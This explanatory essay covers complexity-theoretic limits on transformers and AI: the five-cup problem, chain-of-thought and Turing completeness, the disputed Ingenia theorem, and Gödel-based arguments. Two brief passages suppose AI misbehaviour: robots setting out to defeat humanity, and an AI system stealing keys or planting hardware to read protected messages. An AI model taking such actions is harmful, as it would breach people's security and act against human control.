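In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is as hard as anything in NC1. His method translates any NC1 circuit into a list of shuffles, in which a certain shuffle of the cups stands for "true" and leaving them alone stands for "false". To compute AND, the method combines two lists. List P performs shuffle a if one condition holds and does nothing otherwise, and list Q does the same with shuffle b and a second condition. The combined list performs P, then Q, then undoes P, then undoes Q. If either condition fails, the shuffles cancel and the cups return to where they started. If both hold, the cups end up in a different order, provided that doing a then b gives a different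 result from doing b then a.

With five cups, one can choose a and b so that the result is a shuffle that works in the next round, and the trick can be repeated indefinitely. Each round makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of about 4^d shuffles. Since d grows only as the logarithm of n, the list stays manageable in length. With four cups the trick fails, because everything cancels after at most three rounds, whichever shuffles one picks. The four-cup problem is in TC0.

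One pass through a transformer therefore can't solve the five-cup problem at every length unless TC0 contains all of NC1.

The theorem is about handling lists at every length, so it doesn't show that a particular large model must fail on lists that fit in its window. A transformer with a few dozen layers has enough depth to combine instructions in pairs ten or even twenty times, and twenty rounds are enough for a million instructions. Small networks seem to learn this kind of repeated doubling on a related task. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment with transformers trained to find paths through a network of points. For each point, the transformers kept track of a set of reachable points that grew exponentially with the number of layers.

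A model that is allowed to write down intermediate steps avoids the problem. Starting from ABCDE, it writes BACDE after "swap the first two" and then EBACD after "move the last one to the front". It writes one line per instruction, and a network of fixed depth can easily produce each line because the line depends only on the previous one and a single instruction.

Training can find such a method, at least in a simplified setting. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps, trains a one-layer transformer to follow an object through a list of shuffles by writing down its position after each one. The task was artificial, and the model had no information about the order of its tokens. After training on short lists of rotations, in which exactly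 one instruction leads from any given state to any other, the model could handle far longer lists. With general shuffles, it could handle only lists up to a fixed multiple of the training length. For example, many different shuffles move a cup from second place to fourth, and these similar instructions drew the model's attention away from the relevant one.

Huang and colleagues also found a remedy: they had the model solve lists twice as long as before, trained it on its own written solutions, and repeated. They proved that this eventually lets the model solve the longest lists their set-up allows, and their experimental results with five-object shuffles were consistent with this.

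### What writing adds

The five-cup problem is a special case of something much more general. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a long tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determines what the machine writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. Any program that runs on a laptop can also run on a Turing machine, though more slowly.

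A transformer can imitate this without a tape. For each step of the machine, it writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The last token gives the current state. To find where the head is, the network adds up all the moves so far. It then searches its own text for the most recent step at which the head was in the same cell, and reads off the symbol written there. If the head has never been in that cell, the symbol comes from the original input. For example, after the moves right, right and left, the head is one cell to the right of its starting point, so the network reads the symbol the machine wrote on its second step.

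What a model can do by this method depends on how much it may write, how precisely it stores numbers and what kind of attention it uses. Averaging attention, which theorists call average-hard, gives equal weight to the earlier tokens with the highest relevance score and none to the rest. Softmax attention, which nearly all real models use, gives every token some weight, in proportion to e raised to its score.

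| Tokens of working, for an input of length n | Attention | Bits per number | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax or averaging | Fixed | Only problems in AC0 |
| None | Softmax or averaging | About log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Softmax | About log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Averaging | About log n | Every problem solvable in about n steps, none that needs more than about n² |
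| Any fixed power of n | Averaging | About log n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Averaging | Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Unlimited | Softmax | About log n | Everything a Turing machine can |

As the third row shows, a model that writes only a little working is still in TC0. For a text of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so "a little" here means some small multiple of 20 tokens. The large gain comes when the working is about as long as the input or longer.

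William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomially many steps. They can solve every problem in P because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. They can't solve any others because an ordinary computer can run the transformer, using polynomially many steps for each token.

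This result implies that some limits on neural networks would also be limits on ordinary computers. On his blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions, a transformer could solve such problems in a polynomial number of written steps if and only if P = NP. If it can't, neither can a laptop or a person using a method that a computer could follow.

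For several years, the proofs that transformers can imitate every Turing machine relied on averaging attention, and many also relied on unlimited precision. Softmax is harder to work with because irrelevant tokens dilute the relevant one. Suppose the relevant token among 100,000 has a score of 10 and the others have a score of 0. It receives only 18% of the weight. With a score of 20 it receives 99.98%, but a longer text would require a higher score. Hongjian Jiang, Michael Hahn, Georg Zetzsche and Anthony Lin overcame this difficulty in a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the paper's theorem needs only softmax attention and logarithmic precision.

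Writing is still almost useless to some theoretical transformers. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied models with softmax attention, a fixed number of bits and no positional encodings, the numbers that normally mark each token's place in the text. Such a model can learn only how many times each token occurs in its input, up to some maximum. It can determine whether there are exactly five a's, but not, in general, whether there are more a's than b's. If it writes forever, it ends up in a loop in which no token appears more than once. Today's language models generally have information about position, so this theorem doesn't apply to them, but it shows that writing isn't enough unless a model has some way of finding what it wrote.

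The ceiling on reasoning steps that Guo reports seems to conflict with these results, but it is weak evidence that no choice of weights could do better. The measurements may well be accurate for the designs that Guo tested. Guo attributes the ceiling to the amount of information that a network's depth and width let it move in each step, and found that further training on worked solutions of ideal length recovered less than four percentage points. But a cap on the information per step is not, on its own, a cap on the number of steps, because a transformer that imitates a Turing machine needs to work out only a few symbols at each step, and the text holds everything else.

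A system can be Turing complete, meaning able to imitate every Turing machine, without being generally intelligent. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours, is one example. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for every program, so if there is a program for general intelligence, there are weights for it. But the theorem doesn't show whether such a program exists or how to find the weights.

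### Which limits rest on conjectures?

The bound for a fixed number of bits does not depend on any unproved assumption, so no future discovery will overturn it. In the 1980s mathematicians proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so a single pass with fixed precision cannot decide, at every length, whether a text of a's and b's contains more a's than b's. The bound no longer applies if the precision grows with the length of the text.

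In a paper presented in 2025 at FOCS, a leading theoretical computer science conference, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved an unconditional limit that doesn't depend on fixed precision. Their task is a chain of lookups. For example, given lists of each employee's office, each office's city and each city's mayor, the transformer must find the mayor that goes with a certain employee. For any fixed number L, a transformer with L layers needs a width of at least some positive power of the input's length to carry out a chain of L lookups in one pass. Width combines the size of the vectors, the number of attention units working in parallel and the number of bits of precision. Adding one more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and a chain of thought does the same on a suitable task.

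Their proof relies on the fact that each position in a language model can use only the tokens before it, which restricts how information can travel. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a similar bound for transformers in which every position can use the whole text would be a breakthrough in circuit theory, because it would imply limits on circuits that nobody knows how to prove. We can also conclude little from the theorem about models of realistic size, because "some positive power" might be very small. If it were one hundredth, a text of a million tokens would require a width of only about 1.15, which every transformer exceeds.

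The five-cup limit rests on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. This was still unproved in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 contains everything in P as an open question. A proof of the conjecture would have answered that question, because NC1 lies between TC0 and P. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich helped explain why such a proof is difficult. They showed that, under a standard assumption about cryptography, most of the familiar ways of proving circuits too weak for a task cannot work against TC0.

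However, existing results may be close to a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates, which generalise majority gates, needs slightly more than n wires to compute the parity of n bits. At depth d, it needs at least about n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires, where c is about 2.41. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that the same kind of bound for a problem like the five cups, but with c as close to 1 as one likes, would be enough to show that TC0 ≠ NC1.

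AI systems have recently proved several lower bounds that seemed out of reach. The autumn's proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in an n-by-n table, takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow cautioned about applying its technique to P ≠ NP, and the same caution applies to TC0 and NC1. Aaronson was more struck by a proof from OpenAI that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows as n to the power 9/4. Before that proof, nobody could show that the power was above 2, and he had not expected doing so to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Neither result bears directly on the five cups, but it would be rash to assume that the conjecture will stay open for decades.

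Refuting the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 would matter more than proving it, because many people already act as though it were true. If TC0 equaled NC1, fixed-depth circuits could track the five cups. So could one pass through a transformer whose vectors may grow with the length of the text, because such transformers can do everything in TC0, according to a theorem that Kolaitis and Sengupta cite. The five-cup limit would therefore be false too. By contrast, when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted in October, Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity that the statements researchers had derived from it may still be true.

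None of this would affect a model that writes out its working, because such a model can track the cups whether or not the conjecture is true. All the bounds in this area that cover transformers like those in use apply only to a single pass or to a limited amount of writing. No one has proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve is beyond such a transformer when it can write as much as it needs and reread what it has written.

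### The cost of steps and memory

A model that can imitate a computer can still be much slower than one. A laptop does about a billion simple operations a second. A model that wrote one token for each operation, at 100 tokens a second, would take nearly four months to do the same work. A cleverer method would need fewer tokens for some problems, but not all. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite proofs that, for several natural problems, transformers with hard attention need at least a certain amount of working.

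The amount of computation per token also rises as the text grows, because the network compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Writing a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons for each attention unit in each layer.

A transformer that works in the way described above never erases anything, so the memory it needs grows with how long it works, even when the task itself requires remembering very little. A computer can count to a million using 20 bits, because it can erase each number and reuse the space. The transformer's record of its counting would be at least a million tokens long. Each token also takes up a lot of space. If a model has 100 layers and stores 2,000 two-byte numbers per token in every layer, a full window of 256,000 tokens occupies about 100 gigabytes.

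A model with a full context window has to stop or start discarding text. Strictly speaking, then, a deployed model is not a Turing machine, because it has only finitely many possible states. The same is true of a laptop, which can still do arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the number of different texts that fill a window of 256,000 tokens has more than 1.3 million digits, so the model will not run out of states in practice. Its success on a long problem depends instead on whether it can keep what it needs in the space it has and whether it makes mistakes along the way. Experiments on long puzzles have tested both, and no theorem about circuits predicts their results.

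Tools greatly reduce these demands. A model that can save files may clear its context window and keep only a short summary of its progress, much as a Turing machine overwrites its tape. A code interpreter helps with the cups as it does with long multiplication. Ten lines of Python can simulate a million shuffles in about a second, so the number of layers in the network no longer limits how many shuffles the model can follow.

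## Has it been proved that general intelligence cannot be learned from data?

No, although six cognitive and computer scientists published what they call a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). Even if suitable weights for general intelligence exist, training has to find them. According to the paper, no feasible method of learning from human behaviour could find them, or any other program that behaves like a person. The researchers conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only superficially.

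### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, which guarantees that at least one program behaves like a person.

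To make this precise, they write each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. In the problem they call AI-by-Learning, Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random guess would do so, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat random guessing. Ingenia needs to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

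This is a very low bar. If situations take 100 bits to describe and one in a hundred possible behaviours is human-like, guessing scores 1%. With d = 2, a program that scored 1.01% would pass, and Ingenia would need to find one in only 1 of 10,000 attempts. If even that were infeasible, matching a person would be infeasible too.

### The proof

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the task is to work out whether a small, efficient program can predict a bit, y, from n other bits, x, every time. The solver receives examples, each consisting of an x and a y, and a guarantee that either such a program exists or no program of that size beats a coin flip by more than 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, that margin is 1/2^100.

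Telling perfection from guesswork can be hard because the perfect program may be extremely hard to find. For example, a short program that contains the key can predict every bit of an encrypted message, but the bits look random to anyone without the key. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. An efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance, even one that flips coins and occasionally makes mistakes, would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues' result therefore depends on an unproved assumption closely related to P ≠ NP.

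Now suppose that Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as the "behaviour", so that guessing scores 1/2.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times. If each run succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, then 70,000 runs give about a 99.9% chance of at least one success.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh examples. With 100,000 examples, luck typically moves the score by about 0.16 percentage points, so a lead of one point over guessing stands out.
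4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that it doesn't.

Ingenia's method will almost certainly find something better than guessing if a perfect program exists, but if none exists, there is nothing better to find. The procedure would therefore solve a problem that supposedly has no efficient solution, so Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

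They conclude from the theorem that learning may work in trivially simple situations, but that scaling it up to real life would take astronomical amounts of time and data. They therefore expect existing systems to go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They apply the same reasoning to single abilities such as language, and to building a mind piece by piece, since an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole. If a system seems very human-like, they infer that nobody has tested it critically enough. That makes their conclusion difficult to check by experiment, so the case for it rests almost entirely on the theorem.

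### Every distribution, or only ours?

The theorem does not support these conclusions, because the proof switches from human behaviour to something else halfway through. Guerzhoy (2024) identified the switch in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, also published this rebuttal in 2026.

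Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with Ingenia's examples coming from a distribution of human behaviour, which assigns a probability to every possible example. But in the proof, Ingenia's method receives examples from whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem uses, and these might have nothing to do with people. A method that learns well from human behaviour could fail completely on these other examples. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach a contradiction.

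The proof does work if AI-by-Learning requires a method that succeeds on every distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. But such a method would be a universal learner, which no person is. It could discover any efficient rule from examples, including the rule behind a cipher. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some efficient rules are not learnable.

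Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the general problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly solve even an enormous list if every condition involves only two variables. Anyone who says that a particular list is hard therefore has to examine that list, and a claim that human behaviour is unlearnable likewise requires examining human behaviour.

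The proof doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so it would also apply to photographs and their labels. It would then show that nobody can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012. Its first choice among 1,000 categories was right more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

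Guerzhoy also gives the example of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for images of any size, but the proof would rule it out too. The example therefore avoids a possible objection to using ImageNet, whose pictures have a fixed size, when the theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that it is not a lower bound, because their version of the task is easier than the real one in some ways but harder in another: it requires success on every distribution.

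The low bar makes the theorem even less believable as a claim about people. If it held for human behaviour, no feasible method could produce a program even slightly more human-like than random guessing. Yet a chatbot asked for the capital of France replies with a sentence that a person might well write, while a random string of letters almost never forms one. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to say that this advantage shrinks to almost nothing as situations become more complex. They cite studies in which models differ from people under rigorous testing, but a model can differ from people and still do much better than chance.

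Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns psychologists not to mistake AI systems for minds or for theories of the mind. They expect the sun to die before machine learning produces general intelligence. They do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection there and do not seem to have published a reply elsewhere.

### Could someone repair the proof?

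Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has proved the opposite, and describes three barriers to doing so.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The existing proof requires only that a computer can draw examples efficiently, but a computer can also efficiently produce gibberish that no one would ever say. Someone might try to show that human behaviour is so varied that it is "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy would find such a proof highly interesting, but it would have to account for obvious regularities, such as that people who write English mostly follow its grammar and chess players mostly make legal moves.

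Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn to predict the output from examples. With a one-time pad, a person encrypts a message by shifting each letter by a secret random amount. A neural network without the pad could only guess the result, but another person without it could do no better.

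Less extreme cases have problems too. People usually need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and including their written steps in the data may make the algorithms easier to learn. If the data also include computer code for the algorithms, learning them is probably feasible. Guerzhoy concludes that anyone who relies on an unlearnable part of human behaviour must explain why that part is interesting. The bar is also so low that a program could fail on every cipher and still comfortably beat guessing across human behaviour as a whole.

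The last barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favor some patterns over others when several fit the data. Krizhevsky's network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small detectors to every part of an image. This builds in the assumption that an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears, which is roughly true of photographs. A method with a suitable bias succeeds in days, where a blind search through all possible programs might take longer than the age of the universe. Perhaps nobody will ever find a suitable bias for learning general intelligence, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of that.

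### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to show that no inductive bias is better than any other. An example with two bits is enough to explain them. There are four possible inputs, and the output for each can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Suppose that a learner sees the outputs for three inputs and has to predict the fourth:

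| Input | Output the learner sees | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | hidden | 1 | 0 |

Whichever three outputs the learner sees, two functions fit them and disagree about the fourth. Any fixed rule for predicting the fourth output is therefore right for exactly eight of the 16 functions, and a coin flip does equally well on average. The general theorem extends this to larger problems. Averaged over all possible functions, every method predicts unseen outputs equally well, whether it is a neural network, a coin flip or a human expert.

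Now suppose that switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. Only six functions obey this rule: always 0, always 1, AND, OR, and the two that copy one of the inputs. A learner that always predicts 1 for the input (1, 1) is right about five of the six, with no more data than before, because its bias fits the rule.

The functions that describe the real world are also far more orderly than the average function. There are 2^1024 functions that turn ten bits into one, and fewer than 2^101 of them can be described in 100 bits or less. Nearly all the others are long lists of outputs with no pattern, which nobody needs to learn.

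The theorems rule out a learner that makes no assumptions. But people make many assumptions, such as that objects still exist when nobody is looking at them, so a machine could be as general as a person without being the learner the theorems rule out. Guerzhoy, following the philosopher David Hume, holds that learning from experience works because of how our universe happens to be. A sceptic would therefore need evidence about this universe to argue that it can't work here.

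### Networks that exist but cannot be found

In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that, even for some well-structured problems, an accurate and stable neural network exists but no algorithm can find it. A network is stable if a tiny change to its input cannot cause a large change in its output. The University of Cambridge, where Colbrook and Hansen worked, described the result as a consequence of a mathematical paradox that goes back to Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel.

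The tasks include reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements, as a medical scanner does. In some cases, no training algorithm has more than an even chance of producing a network that is correct to six digits. Some algorithm can reach five digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough. Four digits are possible with limited data. The same pattern holds for K, K − 1 and K − 2 digits, where K is any whole number above 2.

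This happens because a computer can read only finitely many digits of a measurement. Suppose an algorithm must name the cheaper of two routes and can look up each cost to any number of decimal places. If both cost exactly 1, either answer is correct, but the algorithm has to stop reading at some point and choose one, say the left. It would also have chosen the left, wrongly, if the left route had cost slightly more and the difference lay beyond the last digit it read. The tasks in the theorem are more complicated, but the obstacle is similar. As Antun put it, "you can never get the perfect information to build the required neural network".

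A person working out the answer by a fixed procedure would have the same difficulty, because they would also have to stop reading digits. In the route example, the mistake would do almost no harm, but a similar mistake could matter a great deal to a hospital that needs a guarantee that its scanner won't invent or hide a tumour. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen care about such guarantees, and they also identify conditions under which algorithms can find stable networks. But no definition of general intelligence in common use requires six correct digits on the problems in their theorem, so the result does not rule out general intelligence.

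### Must language models make things up?

A language model hallucinates when it confidently states something false. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that, in a formal version of the problem, every language model must hallucinate. They start with any list of language models that a computer could generate, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and number all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than h₁'s answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than h₁'s or h₂'s answer, and so on. The fifth model is therefore wrong about the fifth question and every later one. Training it further doesn't help, because the list can include every later version of it.

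The proof is correct, but it has the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem when applied to real life. It shows that any such list of models will all get some set of "facts" wrong, but not how often they are wrong about the facts of this world, which nobody chose to make them fail. If human thought is a form of computation, the list can include people too, and they will hallucinate in the same sense.

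In 2025 Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued that hallucination is avoidable because a model can decline to answer. They describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The system answers if a question is in the database or is a well-formed calculation, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but few people would find it useful to talk to.

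They attribute much of the problem to how developers test models. On most tests, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only help. They suggest giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, where t is how confident the tester wants a model to be before it answers. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average. This is higher than the zero for "I don't know" only when p is above 75%.

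Declining to answer reduces errors in practice. OpenAI reported that on one factual test its model GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while an older model that hardly ever declined got 75% wrong. The two models answered about the same share correctly (22% and 24%).

Some facts can't be worked out from general principles. A model that was never given a stranger's birthday can only guess or answer that it doesn't know, and the same is true of a person. No machine can answer every possible question correctly, but doing so would take far more than general intelligence, so this limit doesn't prevent a machine from matching people.

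### Hard in the worst case

Many informal arguments also treat a problem's worst cases as typical. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen criticises this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about whether hard problems will keep AI systems from doing much better than people. A proof of NP-hardness generally applies to methods that must find the exact best answer to every instance of a problem. Finding good answers to the instances that come up in practice may be much easier.

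The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is a standard example of an NP-hard problem. The number of possible routes through 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits, but researchers have found the shortest route for one instance of that size. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Delivery companies use similar methods.

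Protein folding is even more relevant to learning. The technologist Ramez Naam cited it as a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially when he argued that rapid progress towards superhuman AI was unlikely. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from examples that biologists had already worked out. It only had to handle proteins from living things, which tend to fold more reliably than arbitrary chains of amino acids because evolution tends to keep the ones that do.

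Another option is to change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at navigating can follow lines or barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for poor vision. The essay quotes Aaronson on the extreme case of robots that set out to defeat humanity. He writes that they would not need efficient solutions to every problem in NP, only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution.

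The venture capital firm Pebblebed has published a more optimistic view, that hard problems set limits no intelligence can overcome. It argues that nature contains so many of these problems that they will limit AI systems much as they limit people. Cryptography is the best example in support of this argument, because designers choose ciphers so that almost every key is hard to find. Cryptography is also a good reason not to accept the claim in *10 quick takes about AGI* that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do.

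But a limit that applies to both people and machines does not keep machines below the human level. It may not even protect the secrets that depend on it. Branwen lists ways in which the US National Security Agency has read protected messages without any mathematical breakthrough, such as stealing keys or intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them. An AI system could presumably try some of the same methods to get the same information.

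### Evolution and childhood

Evolution produced general intelligence on at least one planet, without anyone directing it. Guerzhoy finds it hard to believe that this was an exponentially unlikely accident, but it may have been. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in 10^100, anyone able to wonder about this would live on a planet where it had arisen. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that evolution was likely to produce general intelligence.

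This selection effect can't explain how children learn. More than 100 million babies are born each year, and the great majority learn to behave like people, largely by watching, listening to and interacting with other people. If the Ingenia theorem applied to human behaviour and to every learning method, it would apply to a child's brain too. Evolution gives a child a strong inductive bias, but Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one with that bias built in. The whole human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain.

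Children also learn from far less language than large language models do. They hear something like 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas companies train the models on trillions. This is evidence that today's training methods are inefficient and that better ones are possible. But children also see, touch and move things, and get immediate reactions from the people around them, so their success doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

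It also doesn't show that engineers will find a substitute for the bias that children inherit. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and nobody knows how much of that trial and error engineers would have to repeat.

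## Do arguments from logic and physics rule out general intelligence in any computer?

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that the human mind can do something no computer can. If they are right, the fact that children learn to think tells us little about machines. Some start from a theorem about mathematical proof, and others from the behaviour of complex systems such as the weather, markets and brains. Their arguments are broader than any theorem about transformers because they cover every program a computer could run, but none of them amounts to a proof.

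### A sentence that a machine cannot prove

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms, or starting statements, together with fixed rules for deriving more statements. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write down, for any formal system S that covers simple arithmetic, a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, anyone could confirm this by checking the proof line by line. S can carry out such checks too, so it would also prove that G is false, and S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore doesn't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

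The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a fixed set of starting assumptions and a fixed set of operations, so the arithmetic it can produce as true matches the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine will never produce G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
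4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works for every other machine.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. A program that keeps adding its own Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because it still follows a finite rule, and a person can use that rule to construct another sentence the program will never prove. Lucas likened the debate to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he points to something it can't do. Turing had already objected that each such victory would be petty, since it would be over a single machine. Lucas answered that one victory is enough, because he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better.

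He admitted that the question the machine cannot answer is a "niggling" one. He also thought that engineers might one day reproduce any piece of mind-like behaviour, though no single machine would reproduce all of it. His conclusion is therefore compatible with general intelligence as defined here, because a machine that could do every job a person does would qualify even if it could never prove one enormous statement about its own program.

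### Who can see that the sentence is true?

Most critics attack step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that too. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, points out that ordinary arithmetic is enough for the proof. But by Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove that it is consistent. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent, and Lucas conceded that there is "no absolute proof of this".

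It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent, even if it is hardly more complicated than ordinary arithmetic. One example is ordinary arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation in ordinary arithmetic can show that some even number breaks the rule, which contradicts the added axiom. In 1961 nobody knew whether the conjecture was true, so nobody could see that this system's Gödel sentence was true.

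Lucas answered that the machine is supposed to equal a human mind, and human minds are consistent. People contradict themselves by mistake and correct the mistake when they notice it. An inconsistent machine would assert anything, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, and people don't believe just anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes two ways people could be inconsistent without believing everything. The contradiction might lie so deep in a person's beliefs that it never comes up, or people might reason by a logic in which not everything follows from a contradiction.

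Language models contradict themselves too, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply directly to what they write. We could apply it only to the statements that a model would stand by after careful checking. But then we should do the same for people, which again raises the question of how anyone knows that the checked statements never conflict.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that constructing G requires a thorough understanding of S. A system that matched a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could write its Gödel sentence. A person could then be a machine and be unable to discover what she cannot prove. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help with the construction. But they would still have to show that the system was consistent.

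C. H. Whiteley gave a shorter reply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but it would be odd to conclude that they have a kind of mind that he lacks.

### Penrose's second attempt

Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second, he argues that mathematicians do not find truths by following a "knowably sound" algorithm (a sound algorithm proves only true statements). The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) but sees no threat to AI in it, because mathematicians may be running a sound program that is too complicated for them to verify.

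Penrose thinks mathematicians could verify that a program capturing their reasoning is sound by inspecting its axioms and rules one at a time, since nobody would rely on a rule that seemed dubious. Chalmers replies that a program needn't consist of axioms and rules in any useful sense. A brain simulation or a neural network takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can translate it into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but one of those "rules" might be as complicated as the whole brain.

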